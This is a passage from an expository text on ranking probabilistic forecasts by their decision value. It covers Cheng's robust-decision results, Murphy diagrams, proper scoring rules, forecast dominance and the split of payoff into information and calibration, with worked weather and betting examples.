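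Exact rankings are therefore rare, but because losses are bounded, a forecast that narrowly fails to beat another in every decision can still do little harm. If the true probabilities were (0.5, 0.301, 0.199) instead of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the midpoint would no longer beat r in every decision, but its users would do worse than r's users by at most a tenth of a cent for each dollar by which d varies.

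Forecasts of a quantity show how strict the condition is. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 1. Two forecasts have the right standard deviation, but their means are 21 and 22. The 21-degree forecast has the more accurate mean, but it does not beat the other in every decision. A ticket that pays a dollar if the temperature is between 20.5 and 21.5 is worth 38 cents according to the 21-degree forecast, but only 24 cents according to either the truth or the 22-degree forecast. At a price of 30 cents, a user of the 21-degree forecast buys the ticket and loses 6 cents on average, while a user of the 22-degree forecast doesn't buy it. The 21-degree forecast fails the condition because it is not on the line between the 22-degree forecast and the truth. Forecasts on that line are mixtures of the two and are more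 spread out than either. The halfway mixture also has a mean of 21 degrees, but its standard deviation is about 1.4.

### Cheng's condition for sets of distributions

A published theorem has the same form for a more cautious decision maker. Cheng (2022), in *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty*, studies a person who knows only that the truth belongs to some set S of distributions. The person picks the action whose worst expected payoff over S is highest. Data may let the person replace S with a smaller set S′. Cheng fixes the truth p and both sets, and considers every decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. The choice based on S′ does at least as well under p as the choice based on S in all these problems if and only if

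S′ = αp + (1−α)S for some α between 0 and 1.

So S′ must contain exactly the points that result from moving every member of S the same fraction of the way to p.

When each set holds a single forecast, this is the line condition, and Cheng's proof of sufficiency is the calculation above. But the proof of necessity assumes that S contains the truth and that S′ lies inside S. With one forecast in each set, these assumptions imply that both forecasts equal p. The theorem as stated doesn't cover two wrong forecasts, so necessity needed a separate proof here.

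Cheng's later paper, *Improving Robust Decisions with Data* (2023), gives an example in which the data exclude only a false possibility but still make the decision worse. Netflix is deciding whether to keep recommending a film. Either every user has a 1/3 chance of liking it, or each user has a chance of 3/5 or 1. Recommending the film pays 1 if a user likes it and −1 otherwise. Removing it pays 0 if the user would have liked it and 1 otherwise. The worst-case expected payoff is −1/3 for recommending and 0 for removing, so Netflix starts by removing the film.

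Suppose the true chance is 3/5 for everyone. With enough data, Netflix can rule out 1/3, which raises the worst-case payoff of recommending the film to 1/5, so it switches from removing the film to recommending it. But under the truth, recommending pays only 1/5 on average, while removing pays 2/5. The condition requires both ends of the range to move the same fraction of the way to 3/5, but the data moved the lower end from 1/3 to 3/5 and left the upper end at 1. If both ends had moved halfway to 3/5, the range would be 7/15 to 4/5, and Netflix would still make the correct decision to remove the film.

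The comparison between sets therefore depends on which decision problems it covers. Cheng (2022) shows that in choices between an uncertain option and a guaranteed payoff, the smaller set does at least as well exactly when it still includes the truth, once both sets are extended to include mixtures of their members. General problems need the much stronger condition. With fixed forecasts, a forecast that does at least as well on every bet that one can take or leave also does at least as well in every other decision. This doesn't hold for sets because a cautious person may judge two options by different worst cases, as Netflix does, so comparing the options is not the same as evaluating the difference between them under one distribution.

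The result also depends on this way of being cautious. In another of Cheng's examples, a person instead minimizes the largest possible regret, where regret is the payoff lost by not choosing the best action. Shrinking the set around the truth can then lead to a worse decision, even when the choice is between one uncertain option and a guaranteed payoff.

### Two truths at once

Cheng uses the condition on sets to show that S′ can do at least as well as S in every decision problem under two different truths only if S′ and S are the same set. In that case, the data would have changed nothing.

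This rule does not hold for fixed forecasts. Suppose two forecasts give a coin heads probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The 0.5 forecast outperforms the 0.4 one if the true probability is 0.7, with α = 1/3, and also if it is 0.8, with α = 1/4. The ranking is the same for both true probabilities, even though the forecasts differ.

Each of Cheng's assumptions alone excludes this case. The initial set would contain only the 0.4 forecast, not 0.7 or 0.8, and the revised set would contain only the 0.5 forecast, which is not in the initial set. Some algebra shows that single forecasts are the only kind of exception. Moving all of S a fraction α towards one truth and moving it a fraction β towards another can produce the same set only if both fractions are zero or S has a single member.

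In the later paper, Cheng concludes that data can guarantee improvement in all decision problems only if they identify the true distribution uniquely. That conclusion applies to people whose initial set of possible distributions contains the truth. Comparing two wrong forecasts of a coin can require much less knowledge. For example, someone who is sure only that heads has a probability of at least 0.5 knows that a forecast of 0.5 outperforms a forecast of 0.4.

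### Comparing beliefs signal by signal

Frick, Iijima and Ishii apply the line condition to people who misinterpret information. They fix the true probability of each signal in each of two states and consider two agents who start from the correct prior but have different mistaken beliefs about those probabilities. Each agent sees one signal, updates and acts. The theorem concerns an agent's expected payoff before the signal arrives, calculated with the true probabilities of states and signals, in every decision problem with finitely many actions.

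The first agent does at least as well in all of these problems if, after every signal, the first agent's belief lies between the correct belief and the second agent's. The proof applies the fixed-forecast calculation to each signal, with the correct belief in place of p, and adds up the results. With more than two states, it is enough that the first agent's belief after each signal is on the line segment between the other two beliefs. The 2024 journal version by Frick and colleagues describes this ranking as comparing beliefs signal by signal.

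Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that their ability is high or low and takes a test. A good result is four times as likely if their ability is high, and a bad result is four times as likely if it is low. Bayes' rule puts the probability of high ability at 80% after a good result and 20% after a bad one. One type of biased person raises the likelihood ratio (4 for a good result, 1/4 for a bad one) to some power before updating. A power below 1 means they react too little to the news. The paper cites an experiment by Mobius and colleagues that estimated powers of 0.27 for good news and 0.17 for bad news.

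| Power for good news | Power for bad news | Belief after a good result | Belief after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 (correct) | 80% | 20% |
| 0.27 | 0.17 | 59% | 44% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 57% | 47% |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 67% | 47% |

Someone who uses the estimated powers does at least as well in every decision as someone who uses powers of 0.20 and 0.10, because the estimated powers give beliefs closer to the correct ones after both good and bad results. The estimated powers cannot be ranked against powers of 0.50 and 0.10, which give beliefs closer to the correct ones after a good result but further from them after a bad one.

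This last conclusion relies on the converse of the theorem, which requires an extra assumption. The signals must have an order, such as from bad news to good, and between any two signals there must be a dividing line that separates their likelihood ratios in the same way for both agents and for the truth. The proof takes a signal that leaves the first agent's belief outside the required range and builds a choice between two actions around it. After every other signal, both agents choose the correct action, so the first agent's mistake after this one decides the comparison. Without the assumption, a gain after one signal may offset a loss after another in the same problem. Such offsets are central when forecasts vary from case to case. The converse also covers only decisions made after a single signal, and Frick and colleagues obtain a different ranking for long sequences of signals.

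The paper compares its argument with earlier work on self-control, in which a person's welfare rises as the preferences that guide their choices get closer to their original ones. The same proof works in both settings because it only requires that q's user maximize a mixture of the true expected payoff and the expected payoff that r's user maximizes, whether the mixture comes from beliefs or from tastes.

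### Rankings for narrower kinds of decision

People rarely face every conceivable decision problem, and considering only some of them allows many more pairs of forecasts to be ranked. Cheng (2023) calls a decision problem *monotone* if every available action pays λg(y) + c, where g is the same for all actions, and λ ≥ 0 and c are numbers specific to each action. The actions are then stakes of different sizes on the same quantity. Under some assumptions, an employer who offers a worker a fixed wage plus a share of output faces a monotone problem, because the employer's payoff from each contract depends on the worker's productivity only through its square.

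In these problems, a cautious person who replaces a set with a smaller one that still includes the truth never does worse and sometimes does better. Cheng also shows that this result fails for practically any choice between two actions that isn't monotone, because switching to a smaller set that includes the truth can then lead to a worse action.

The same restriction gives a simple test for fixed forecasts. In a monotone problem, a forecast affects the choice only through its expected value for g. Across all problems built on a given g, q therefore outperforms r exactly when E_q[g] lies between E_r[g] and E_p[g]. If E_q[g] lies outside that range, a ticket that pays g can be priced between E_q[g] and the nearer of the other two values. Someone relying on q then makes the wrong choice about buying the ticket, while someone relying on r makes the right one.

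We can apply this to the close forecast for the first match, (0.45, 0.35, 0.20). A club's income might depend on its league points, with three for a win and one for a draw. The home team's expected points are 1.8 under the truth, 1.7 under the close forecast and 0.9 under r. The close forecast is therefore at least as good as r for anyone who only decides how much to stake on those points. This isn't true for people who bet on draws, because the close forecast gives a draw a probability of 0.35, while r gives the true probability of 0.3.

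The 21-degree forecast does at least as well as the 22-degree one in a broader class of decisions, those where the difference between the payoffs of any two available actions either never falls or never rises as the temperature increases. Deciding how many ice creams to stock can reasonably be described this way. The 22-degree forecast puts more weight on high temperatures than the 21-degree one, which puts more weight on them than the truth does. If the two forecasts lead to different actions, the one chosen under the 21-degree forecast must be better suited to cooler weather, so its advantage over the other action is at least as large under the truth. Cheng proves a similar result for cautious decision makers whose possible distributions can all be ordered from low to high in this way. The ticket on a temperature between 20.5 and 21.5 falls outside the class, because its payoff rises and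 then falls as the day gets warmer.

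## Forecasts that vary from case to case

Most models in use give different probabilities in different cases. A weather model's chance of rain depends on the day's wind and pressure, and a hospital model's chance of recovery depends on the patient. Suppose that two models, A and B, forecast a yes-or-no outcome. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and write A and B for the probabilities that the models give in the case at hand. All three vary from case to case, so a model's long-run expected payoff is now an average over cases as well as outcomes. Model A outperforms model B if and only if

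E[(Y − t)·1{A > t}] ≥ E[(Y − t)·1{B > t}] for every t between 0 and 1.

Here 1{A > t} equals 1 when A is above t and 0 otherwise. The left-hand side is the average gain of someone who uses A to decide whether to buy a ticket that costs t dollars and pays a dollar if the event happens. To compare the models in every decision problem, it is therefore enough to compare them at every ticket price.

### Splitting a decision into tickets

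The commuter who loses 4 by getting wet and 1 by carrying an umbrella takes the umbrella when q, the forecast chance of rain, is above one quarter. With y = 1 for rain, the commuter's payoff is

−4y + 4(y − 0.25)·1{q > 0.25}.

The term −4y is the payoff from never carrying an umbrella, and the forecast doesn't affect it. The rest is the payoff from four tickets that each cost 25 cents and pay a dollar if it rains. Taking the umbrella lowers the payoff by 1 on a dry day and raises it by 3 on a wet one, just as buying the four tickets would.

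Suppose the commuter also owns a raincoat, and that wearing it has a payoff of −0.6 on a dry day and −1.6 on a wet one. The best choice is now to take nothing when the chance of rain is below 20%, the raincoat between 20% and 40%, and the umbrella above 40%. The payoff becomes

−4y + 3(y − 0.2)·1{q > 0.2} + (y − 0.4)·1{q > 0.4}.

The commuter now acts like someone who buys three tickets at 20 cents each when the forecast is above 20%, and one more at 40 cents when the forecast is above 40%.

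Any decision about a yes-or-no outcome splits up in this way. Plot each action's expected payoff against q. Each plot is a straight line, and as q rises from 0 to 1 the highest line changes at certain thresholds. At a threshold t, the new action's line crosses the old one's and is steeper by some amount w. Switching therefore changes the payoff by w(y − t), which is the payoff from w tickets at price t. A user with forecast q has made every switch whose threshold is below q, so

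u(a(q), y) = u(a(0), y) + Σ_k w_k (y − t_k)·1{q > t_k},

where a(0) is the action of someone who is certain that the event won't happen, and every w_k is positive. If there are infinitely many actions, an integral replaces the sum.

Write G_A(t) for A's average ticket gain, E[(Y − t)·1{A > t}]. Averaging the formula over cases gives

V(A) − V(B) = Σ_k w_k [G_A(t_k) − G_B(t_k)],

because the term with a(0) is the same for both models. If A's ticket gain is at least as high as B's at every price, no term in the sum is negative, so A does at least as well in every decision problem. The converse holds because buying a ticket is itself a decision problem, so a single price at which A's users earn less is enough to stop A from outperforming B.

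The condition doesn't depend on what the user does when a forecast equals t exactly. In the formula, the user then declines the ticket. A user who bought it would gain, on average, as much as a user facing a price just below t, and the condition already covers those prices.

### Worse in half the cases, better overall

The condition compares averages over all cases, so A can outperform B without being better in every case. Suppose the wind blows from the west on half of all days and from the east on the other half. It rains on 80% of west-wind days and 20% of east-wind days. Model A forecasts a 0.6 chance of rain in a west wind and 0.55 in an east wind, while model B forecasts 0.7 and 0.75.

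Model B is closer to the truth on west-wind days, where it is off by 0.1 and A by 0.2. It is much further off on east-wind days. The average gains from a ticket on rain are:

| Price | A's user buys on | B's user buys on | A's user gains | B's user gains | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | all days | all days | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0 |
| $0.57 | west-wind days | all days | $0.115 | −$0.07 | $0.185 |
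| $0.65 | no days | all days | $0 | −$0.15 | $0.15 |
| $0.72 | no days | east-wind days | $0 | −$0.26 | $0.26 |
| $0.80 | no days | no days | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When a ticket costs 65 cents, B's user gains an average of 15 cents on west-wind days, when the ticket is worth 80 cents, and loses an average of 45 cents on east-wind days, when it is worth 20. A's user misses the gain but avoids the loss. The two kinds of day are equally common, so A's user does better by an average of (45 − 15)/2 = 15 cents a day. A's user does at least as well as B's at every other price, so A outperforms B. This also holds for decisions with many actions, because each is equivalent to a sum of ticket decisions.

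The ranking depends on how common each kind of day is. If the wind blew from the west on three quarters of days, B's user would gain 5 cents on average from tickets priced at 60 cents, and A's user would gain nothing. A outperforms B as long as the wind blows from the west on at most two thirds of days. One model can therefore outperform another in one town but not in the next, even if the chance of rain for each wind direction is the same in both towns.

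### Payoffs that depend on the case

The condition assumes that payoffs depend only on the action and the outcome. That assumption fails for a sailing club that goes out only in a west wind. The club has nothing at stake on other days, so B's mistakes in an east wind don't matter to it. When it decides whether to buy rain insurance at 65 cents per dollar of damage, it gains 15 cents on average by relying on B and nothing by relying on A.

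If payoffs can depend on the group a case belongs to, then in some decision problems the decision affects the payoff in only one group. To outperform B in every decision problem, A must therefore outperform B within every group. Each model's forecast is fixed within a group, so the condition for fixed forecasts applies, and A's forecast in each group must lie on the line segment between B's forecast and the truth. If it does, adding up the groups shows that A does at least as well as B overall. Here A meets the condition in an east wind, since 0.55 is between 0.75 and 0.2, but fails it in a west wind, since 0.6 is not between 0.7 and 0.8.

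The appropriate condition depends on the users. If prices vary from day to day for reasons unrelated to the wind or the rain, the average over all days is still the right comparison. If the stakes or the threshold depend on the case, the average can mislead. For example, a doctor's threshold for surgery may be higher for frail patients, and then a model's accuracy for frail patients matters most at high thresholds.

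Some published results, such as the ranking of biased learners by Frick and colleagues, compare beliefs signal by signal even though payoffs do not depend on the signal. The ranking's condition on each signal is necessary only if a common dividing line separates the signals for both learners and for the truth. In the example, where the signal is the wind, a west wind is the stronger sign of rain in truth and according to A, but the weaker sign according to B, so no common dividing line exists. A can therefore outperform B even though A's west-wind forecast is worse.

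If the same line separates the two groups' probabilities under both models, gains in one group can't make up for losses in the other at any given price. Suppose A gave 0.6 in a west wind and 0.3 in an east wind, and B gave 0.7 and 0.4. Every west-wind probability would then be above one half and every east-wind probability below it. At a price of 65 cents, neither user would buy in an east wind. Only B's user would buy in a west wind, earning 7.5 cents more per day on average than A's user. B's larger error in an east wind would cost its user money only at prices between 30 and 40 cents. B would therefore be the better model for a decision problem made up only of 65-cent tickets.

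### Proper scoring rules as weights on thresholds

A proper scoring rule sets up a decision problem in which the action is to announce a probability. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, under mild technical conditions, every such rule has the form

S(q, y) = φ(y) − [φ(q) + φ′(q)(y − q)],

where φ is a convex function with slope φ′, and lower scores are better. To see the link with decisions, let φ(q) be the highest expected payoff available to someone who believes q. The expression in square brackets is the straight line that touches φ at q, evaluated at the outcome. This is the payoff from acting on q. The term φ(y) is the payoff of someone who knew the outcome in advance. A proper score is therefore the payoff that a person loses in some decision problem by acting on the forecast instead of knowing the outcome.

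Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that these scores are weighted sums over thresholds. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, trace the result back to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. For each threshold t there is an *elementary score*, which is:

- t if the forecast is above t and the event doesn't happen;
- 1 − t if the forecast is at or below t and the event happens;
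- 0 otherwise.

The elementary score at ticket price t is the loss a buyer would regret, either spending t on a worthless ticket or missing a profit of 1 − t. Every proper scoring rule is a sum or integral of elementary scores with nonnegative weights. A therefore does at least as well as B at every ticket price exactly when A's average score is at least as good as B's under every proper scoring rule. Ehm and colleagues call this relation *forecast dominance*.

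The familiar scoring rules differ only in the weight they give each threshold. The Brier score, (q − y)², gives every threshold a weight of 2. The logarithmic score, minus the log of the probability given to what happened, gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) uses the same integral to describe the loss functions used to train classifiers in machine learning.

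Two scoring rules with different weights can disagree about which forecast is better. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares several agencies' forecasts of solar flares. A Korean forecast has a better (lower) Brier score than one from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But the Korean forecast's logarithmic score is infinite, because at least once it gave zero probability to an outcome that then happened. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the logarithmic score makes such a mistake "an unforgivable sin". That penalty is reasonable for someone who sells insurance against very rare events, but too harsh for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

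If one model outperforms another, the choice of scoring rule doesn't matter. In the wind example, A has the better Brier score (0.24 against 0.32) and the better logarithmic score (0.68 against 0.85). On west-wind days alone, B has the better score under both rules.

### How to read a Murphy diagram

Ehm and colleagues plot each model's average elementary score against the threshold. They call the plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who described similar diagrams for weather forecasts in 1977. The height of a model's curve at t is

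(1 − t)·Pr(Y = 1) − G(t),

where G(t) is the model's average ticket gain. The term (1 − t)·Pr(Y = 1) is what a person who knew the outcomes would gain, and it is the same for every model. Lower curves are better, and the gap between two curves at t is the difference between their users' average gains on a ticket at that price. Model A outperforms model B exactly when A's curve is never above B's.

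In the wind example, both curves start at zero and rise with a slope of one half, because at low prices both users buy every day and waste t dollars on the half of days that stay dry. A's curve drops from 0.275 to 0.10 at a price of 0.55, where A's user stops buying in an east wind. It jumps to 0.20 at 0.60, because A's user also stops buying in a west wind, when tickets are still worth more than their price. It then falls steadily to zero. B's curve keeps rising to 0.35 at a price of 0.70, where it jumps to 0.40 because B's user now buys only in an east wind, when rain is less likely. At 0.75 it drops to 0.125 and joins A's curve.

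Someone with a single decision needs only one or two points on the diagram. The umbrella commuter multiplies the gap between the curves at 0.25 by four. The commuter with a raincoat adds three times the gap at 0.2 to the gap at 0.4. A city that cancels its fireworks when the chance of a thunderstorm is above 60%, an example from *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024), uses the gap at 0.6. If a user's costs change, *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) recommends reading the same diagram at the new threshold.

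The curve's height at one half is half the share of cases in which the forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. The area under the curve is half the average Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues double the elementary scores, so in their diagrams the height at one half is the misclassification rate and the area is the average Brier score. Numbers from two papers are directly comparable only if both use the same scale, but the scale doesn't affect which curve is lower.

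If the curves cross, neither model outperforms the other at every threshold. For example, A's curve crosses that of a model that gives rain a 50% chance every day. The constant model's curve is lower at thresholds between 0.50 and 0.55, where A's user buys tickets that aren't worth the price on average. A's curve is lower between 0.55 and 0.60, where A's user buys only in a west wind. Elsewhere the curves coincide. The choice between the models therefore depends on whether a user's threshold is just below or just above 0.55.

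A plot can show that curves cross, but small crossings are easy to miss. If the models use only finitely many probabilities, a short calculation can determine whether the curves cross. Purchases don't change between two neighbouring forecast values, so each curve is a straight line there. It is therefore enough to compare the curves at each forecast value and just below it. In the wind example, the forecast values to check are 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75.

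The curves often cross. Ehm and colleagues draw the diagram for ten forecasters who each gave probabilities for 21 events, in artificial data modelled on a public forecasting project. Only three of the 45 pairs can be ranked. One forecaster has the lowest curve over a wide range of thresholds, but four others each have the single lowest curve at other thresholds. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) describes this as a trade-off in which users don't have to choose a scoring rule in advance, but the diagram may not rank either forecast above the other.

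Averaging over a range of decision thresholds always ranks the models, but the ranking depends on the range. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares two simulated forecasters of the time until an event. The optimistic one does better on average across thresholds of up to six months, but the pessimistic one does better across thresholds of up to twelve.

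### Three or more outcomes

With three outcomes, a bet that one can accept or decline serves the same purpose as the ticket. Such bets are enough to compare two fixed forecasts, but not forecasts that vary from case to case.

Suppose that home wins, draws and away wins are equally common. For half of all matches, model C correctly rules out one result and gives the other two 50% each. For the other half, it gives each result one third. For every match, model D gives one result 50% and the other two 25% each, and the result it favours occurs half the time. Each result is equally likely to be the one that C rules out or D favours.

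Model C does at least as well as D on every bet. Let the bet pay d₁, d₂ and d₃ on the three results, and let D₀ be their sum. The average gains, multiplied by 12, are

- for C's user: Σ max(0, D₀ − dᵢ) + 2·max(0, D₀);
- for D's user: Σ max(0, D₀ + dᵢ).

If D's user accepts only when the favourite is the first result, the gain is D₀ + d₁. This equals (D₀ − d₂) + (D₀ − d₃), and C's user gains at least that much. If D's user accepts when the favourite is either of the first two results, the gain is (D₀ − d₃) + 2D₀, and C's user again gains at least that much. If D's user always accepts, the gain is 4D₀, and C's user could gain the same by always accepting.

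But suppose the user must guess the result and wins a dollar for a correct guess. D's user is right half the time. C's user is right half the time when C has ruled out a result and a third of the time otherwise, or 5/12 of the time overall (about 42%). D does better on this decision, but anyone who compared C and D only on yes-or-no questions about each result would never find a reason to prefer D. *The Convexity and Design of Composite Multiclass Losses* (2012) reports that early methods for classifying cases into several categories reduced the task to yes-or-no questions.

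The guessing game isn't a sum of bets. The possible forecasts form a triangle, and the best expected payoff forms a surface above it. A bet folds this surface along a straight line that runs right across the triangle, where the user is indifferent between accepting and declining. Adding bets together only adds more folds of this kind. The guessing game has three folds, one for each pair of results, that meet and end at the centre of the triangle, and no sum of bets can produce a fold that ends inside the triangle.

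Adding the guessing game to the list of basic decisions wouldn't solve the problem. With two outcomes, tickets are the only decisions that don't split into simpler ones, apart from changes of scale and payoffs that the forecast doesn't affect. Ehm and colleagues cite proofs by Johansen (1974) and Bronshtein (1978) that, with three or more outcomes, the decisions that don't split are dense, meaning that every decision problem has one arbitrarily close to it. A list of basic decisions would be practically as long as the list of all decisions, so there is no Murphy diagram for the general case.

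### Forecasts of a mean

Forecasts can also be compared threshold by threshold when the outcome is a number and every action pays a constant plus a multiple of it. Ehm and colleagues give the example of an investor who can pay t for a start-up's future profit or loss, Y. The investor needs only a forecast X of the mean of Y and invests if X is above t. The average gain is E[(Y − t)·1{X > t}], as with tickets, except that t can now be any amount of money. One forecast does at least as well as another in all such decisions if and only if its average gain is at least as high at every t.

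If the government taxes profits at 50% and allows no deduction for losses, the investor's payoff is no longer linear in Y, and a good forecast of the mean isn't enough. Ehm and colleagues show that the investor should then use the 1/3-expectile, a variant of the mean that gives possible losses twice the weight of possible profits. It has its own family of elementary scores and its own Murphy diagram, as do quantiles, which suit bets with fixed stakes on whether Y exceeds some level.

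Krüger and Ziegel (2019), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, look for conditions under which one forecast of a mean dominates another. They start by splitting the average gain in two:

E[(Y − t)·1{X > t}] = E[(X − t)·1{X > t}] + E[(Y − X)·1{X > t}].

The term with X − t is the gain the forecast's user expects. The term with Y − X is a correction that adds the amount by which outcomes exceed forecasts when the user invests. The same formula holds for yes-or-no outcomes. When rain tickets cost 57 cents, B's user expects to gain 15.5 cents a day but loses 7, because the correction is −22.5 cents. A's user expects to gain only 1.5 cents a day but gains 11.5.

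If both forecasts are calibrated, the correction is zero. One then dominates the other exactly when its forecasts are more spread out in the convex order, which also appears in Blackwell's theorem. One forecast can dominate even if the forecasters have no information in common. For example, suppose that Y is the sum of four independent shocks with the same mean-zero distribution. A forecaster who knows two of the shocks and announces their sum dominates one who knows and announces only one of the other two.

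Another condition covers forecasters who have the same information but process it imperfectly. Each forecast equals the best possible forecast m plus an error. Given the information, the errors are symmetric around zero and unrelated to whatever makes Y differ from m. Forecast A dominates forecast B if, for every size, A's error is no more likely than B's to exceed that size. Suppose t is above m, so that investing is a mistake. A forecaster invests only when the error is larger than t − m, which is no more likely for A than for B. The same argument holds for t below m with the signs reversed. A's error may still be larger than B's in a particular case because, as in the wind example, A needs to be better only on average. Krüger and Ziegel apply the result to two regression models with the same variables. The model that estimates its coefficients more precisely dominates if the estimation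 errors are normal.

They also treat forecasts that follow a joint normal distribution with the outcome and have the right overall mean. Two numbers describe such a forecast: its standard deviation, or spread, and its slope, which is the average change in Y when the forecast rises by one. A calibrated forecast has a slope of 1, and a forecast that swings too widely has a slope below 1. Each row of the table is enough for A to dominate B:

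| Spread | Slopes |
|---|---|
| A's is at least as large as B's | A's is at least 1 and B's is at most 1 |
| A's is no larger than B's | both are between 0 and 1, and A has at least as high a covariance with Y |
| A's is no larger than B's | A's is zero or positive and B's is zero or negative |
| the two are equal | A's is higher than B's |
| the two give equal correlations with Y | both are above 1 or both are below 1, and A's is closer to 1 |

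Neither forecast has to be calibrated in any of these rows. For example, Krüger and Ziegel estimate that professional forecasts of current-quarter US inflation have a spread of 0.92 and a slope of 0.90, while repeating the latest published inflation figure gives a spread of 1.16 and a slope of 0.47. Both slopes are below 1, but on these estimates the professional forecasts dominate because they vary less and have a higher covariance with actual inflation, 0.76 against 0.63.

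Some pairs of forecasts fit none of the rows, and one forecast may or may not dominate the other. In the normal case, a forecast cannot dominate one that has a higher correlation with the outcome. To check whether the forecast with the higher correlation dominates, one can use Krüger and Ziegel's formula for the difference between the two forecasts' elementary scores and evaluate it at each threshold.

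## Information and calibration as separate sources of payoff

People who rely on a forecast can earn less than they could for two reasons. The forecast may barely distinguish cases in which the event happens from those in which it doesn't, or its probabilities may not match the true frequencies. Correcting the probabilities removes the mismatch but can't add information. Any model's long-run payoff is exactly the payoff from its information minus the loss from taking its probabilities at face value.

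### Splitting the payoff

Write κ(q) for the true frequency of the event among the cases in which a model forecasts q. If it rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 95%, then κ(0.95) = 0.8. For a given decision problem, let U(r) be the highest expected payoff available when the event has probability r:

U(r) = max_a [r·u(a, 1) + (1 − r)·u(a, 0)].

As in Blackwell's theorem, U is convex because it is the highest of several straight lines, one for each action. Someone who acts on q picks the action whose line touches U at q. In these cases the event happens with frequency κ(q), so the average payoff is the height of that line at κ(q), which is U(q) + U′(q)(κ(q) − q). Someone who knew κ(q) would have earned U(κ(q)). The shortfall is

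D_U(κ, q) = U(κ) − U(q) − U′(q)(κ − q).

Mathematicians call this the Bregman divergence of U. It is never negative, because a convex function never falls below its tangents. Where U has a corner at q, U′(q) is the slope of the chosen action's line. Averaging over all cases gives

V = E[U(κ(q))] − E[D_U(κ(q), q)].

The *information term*, E[U(κ(q))], is the expected payoff of a user who knows the true frequency of the outcome for each forecast. The *calibration loss*, E[D_U(κ(q), q)], is the expected payoff a user loses by not knowing these frequencies.

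For a ticket at price t, D_U is |κ − t| if q and κ are on opposite sides of t, and zero otherwise. If a forecast is 95% when it should be 80%, its user loses nothing on tickets priced at 50 cents, but loses 10 cents on average on each ticket priced at 90 cents. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula, multiplied by the stakes, for any choice between two actions.

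A model is calibrated when κ(q) = q for every forecast it gives. The calibration loss is then zero in every decision problem, and V = E[U(q)]. One calibrated model therefore outperforms another exactly when its forecasts are more spread out in the convex order, which by Blackwell's theorem means it is more informative. An uncalibrated model has a positive loss in some decision problem, because a ticket can always be priced between q and κ(q). The split also holds with three or more outcomes if q and κ are lists of probabilities.

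### An overconfident model with better information

Suppose that each of two models sorts cases into two equally common groups. Model A forecasts 0.6 for one group and 0.4 for the other, and it is calibrated. Model B's groups have true frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2, but it forecasts 0.95 and 0.05. The average gains from a ticket are:

| Price | Acting on A | Acting on B | Acting on B after correction to 0.8 and 0.2 |
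|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.35 | $0.40 |
| $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| $0.70 | $0 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| $0.90 | $0 | −$0.05 | $0 |

B does better at every price between 20 and 80 cents. At 90 cents, B's user buys tickets worth only 80 cents, and at 10 cents, B's user passes up tickets worth 20 cents. Neither model does better at every price. The last column shows B's information term. Subtracting the column before it gives B's calibration loss, which is 5 cents at prices of 10 and 90 cents and zero at the other three.

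Recalibration replaces each forecast q with κ(q). This removes the calibration loss and leaves the information term unchanged. After recalibration, B outperforms A because the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 contains the interval from 0.4 to 0.6.

Recalibration can also eliminate one model's advantage over another. In the wind example, model A outperformed model B only because its calibration loss was smaller. Both models distinguish the two winds perfectly, so after recalibration both would forecast 0.8 in a west wind and 0.2 in an east wind.

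### The same split in forecast scores

A proper score is the payoff lost in some decision problem, so an average score also splits into an information part and a calibration part. Meteorologists have used this split for the Brier score since the 1960s and 1970s, and Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg extended it to every proper score for yes-or-no events. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) derives it for any finite number of outcomes, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) states it for sequences of forecasts. *Calibeating* (2022) describes the information part, called refinement, as the lowest score achievable by relabelling the forecasts, for example by replacing every forecast of 95% with the same other number.

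Model A's Brier score is 0.24, all of it from refinement. Model B's is 0.1825, the sum of 0.16 for refinement and 0.0225 (0.15 squared) for miscalibration. B also has the better logarithmic score, 0.64 against 0.67. Both of these popular scores favour B, even though B's user loses money at 90 cents and A's user doesn't.

If B forecast the more extreme 0.99 and 0.01 for the same groups, the two scores would rank A and B differently. B's Brier score would be 0.196, still better than A's, but its logarithmic score would be 0.93, much worse than A's. Bröcker warns that there is no general rule for how a score will rank uncalibrated forecasts, even when one of them is *sufficient* for the other, meaning more informative in Blackwell's sense. B is sufficient for A, but its miscalibration can still give it a worse score.

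Refinement alone doesn't determine which system has the higher payoff either. A supplement to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* compares two calibrated systems. One forecasts 1/2 in two thirds of cases, 0 in a sixth and 1 in a sixth. The other forecasts about 0.21 in half of cases and about 0.79 in the other half. Both have a Brier score of 1/6 and, because they are calibrated, the same refinement. At a decision threshold of 1/4, the three-valued system has the higher payoff (0.292 against 0.269), but at 1/2 the two-valued system does (0.144 against 0.083).

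### What recalibration can and can't repair

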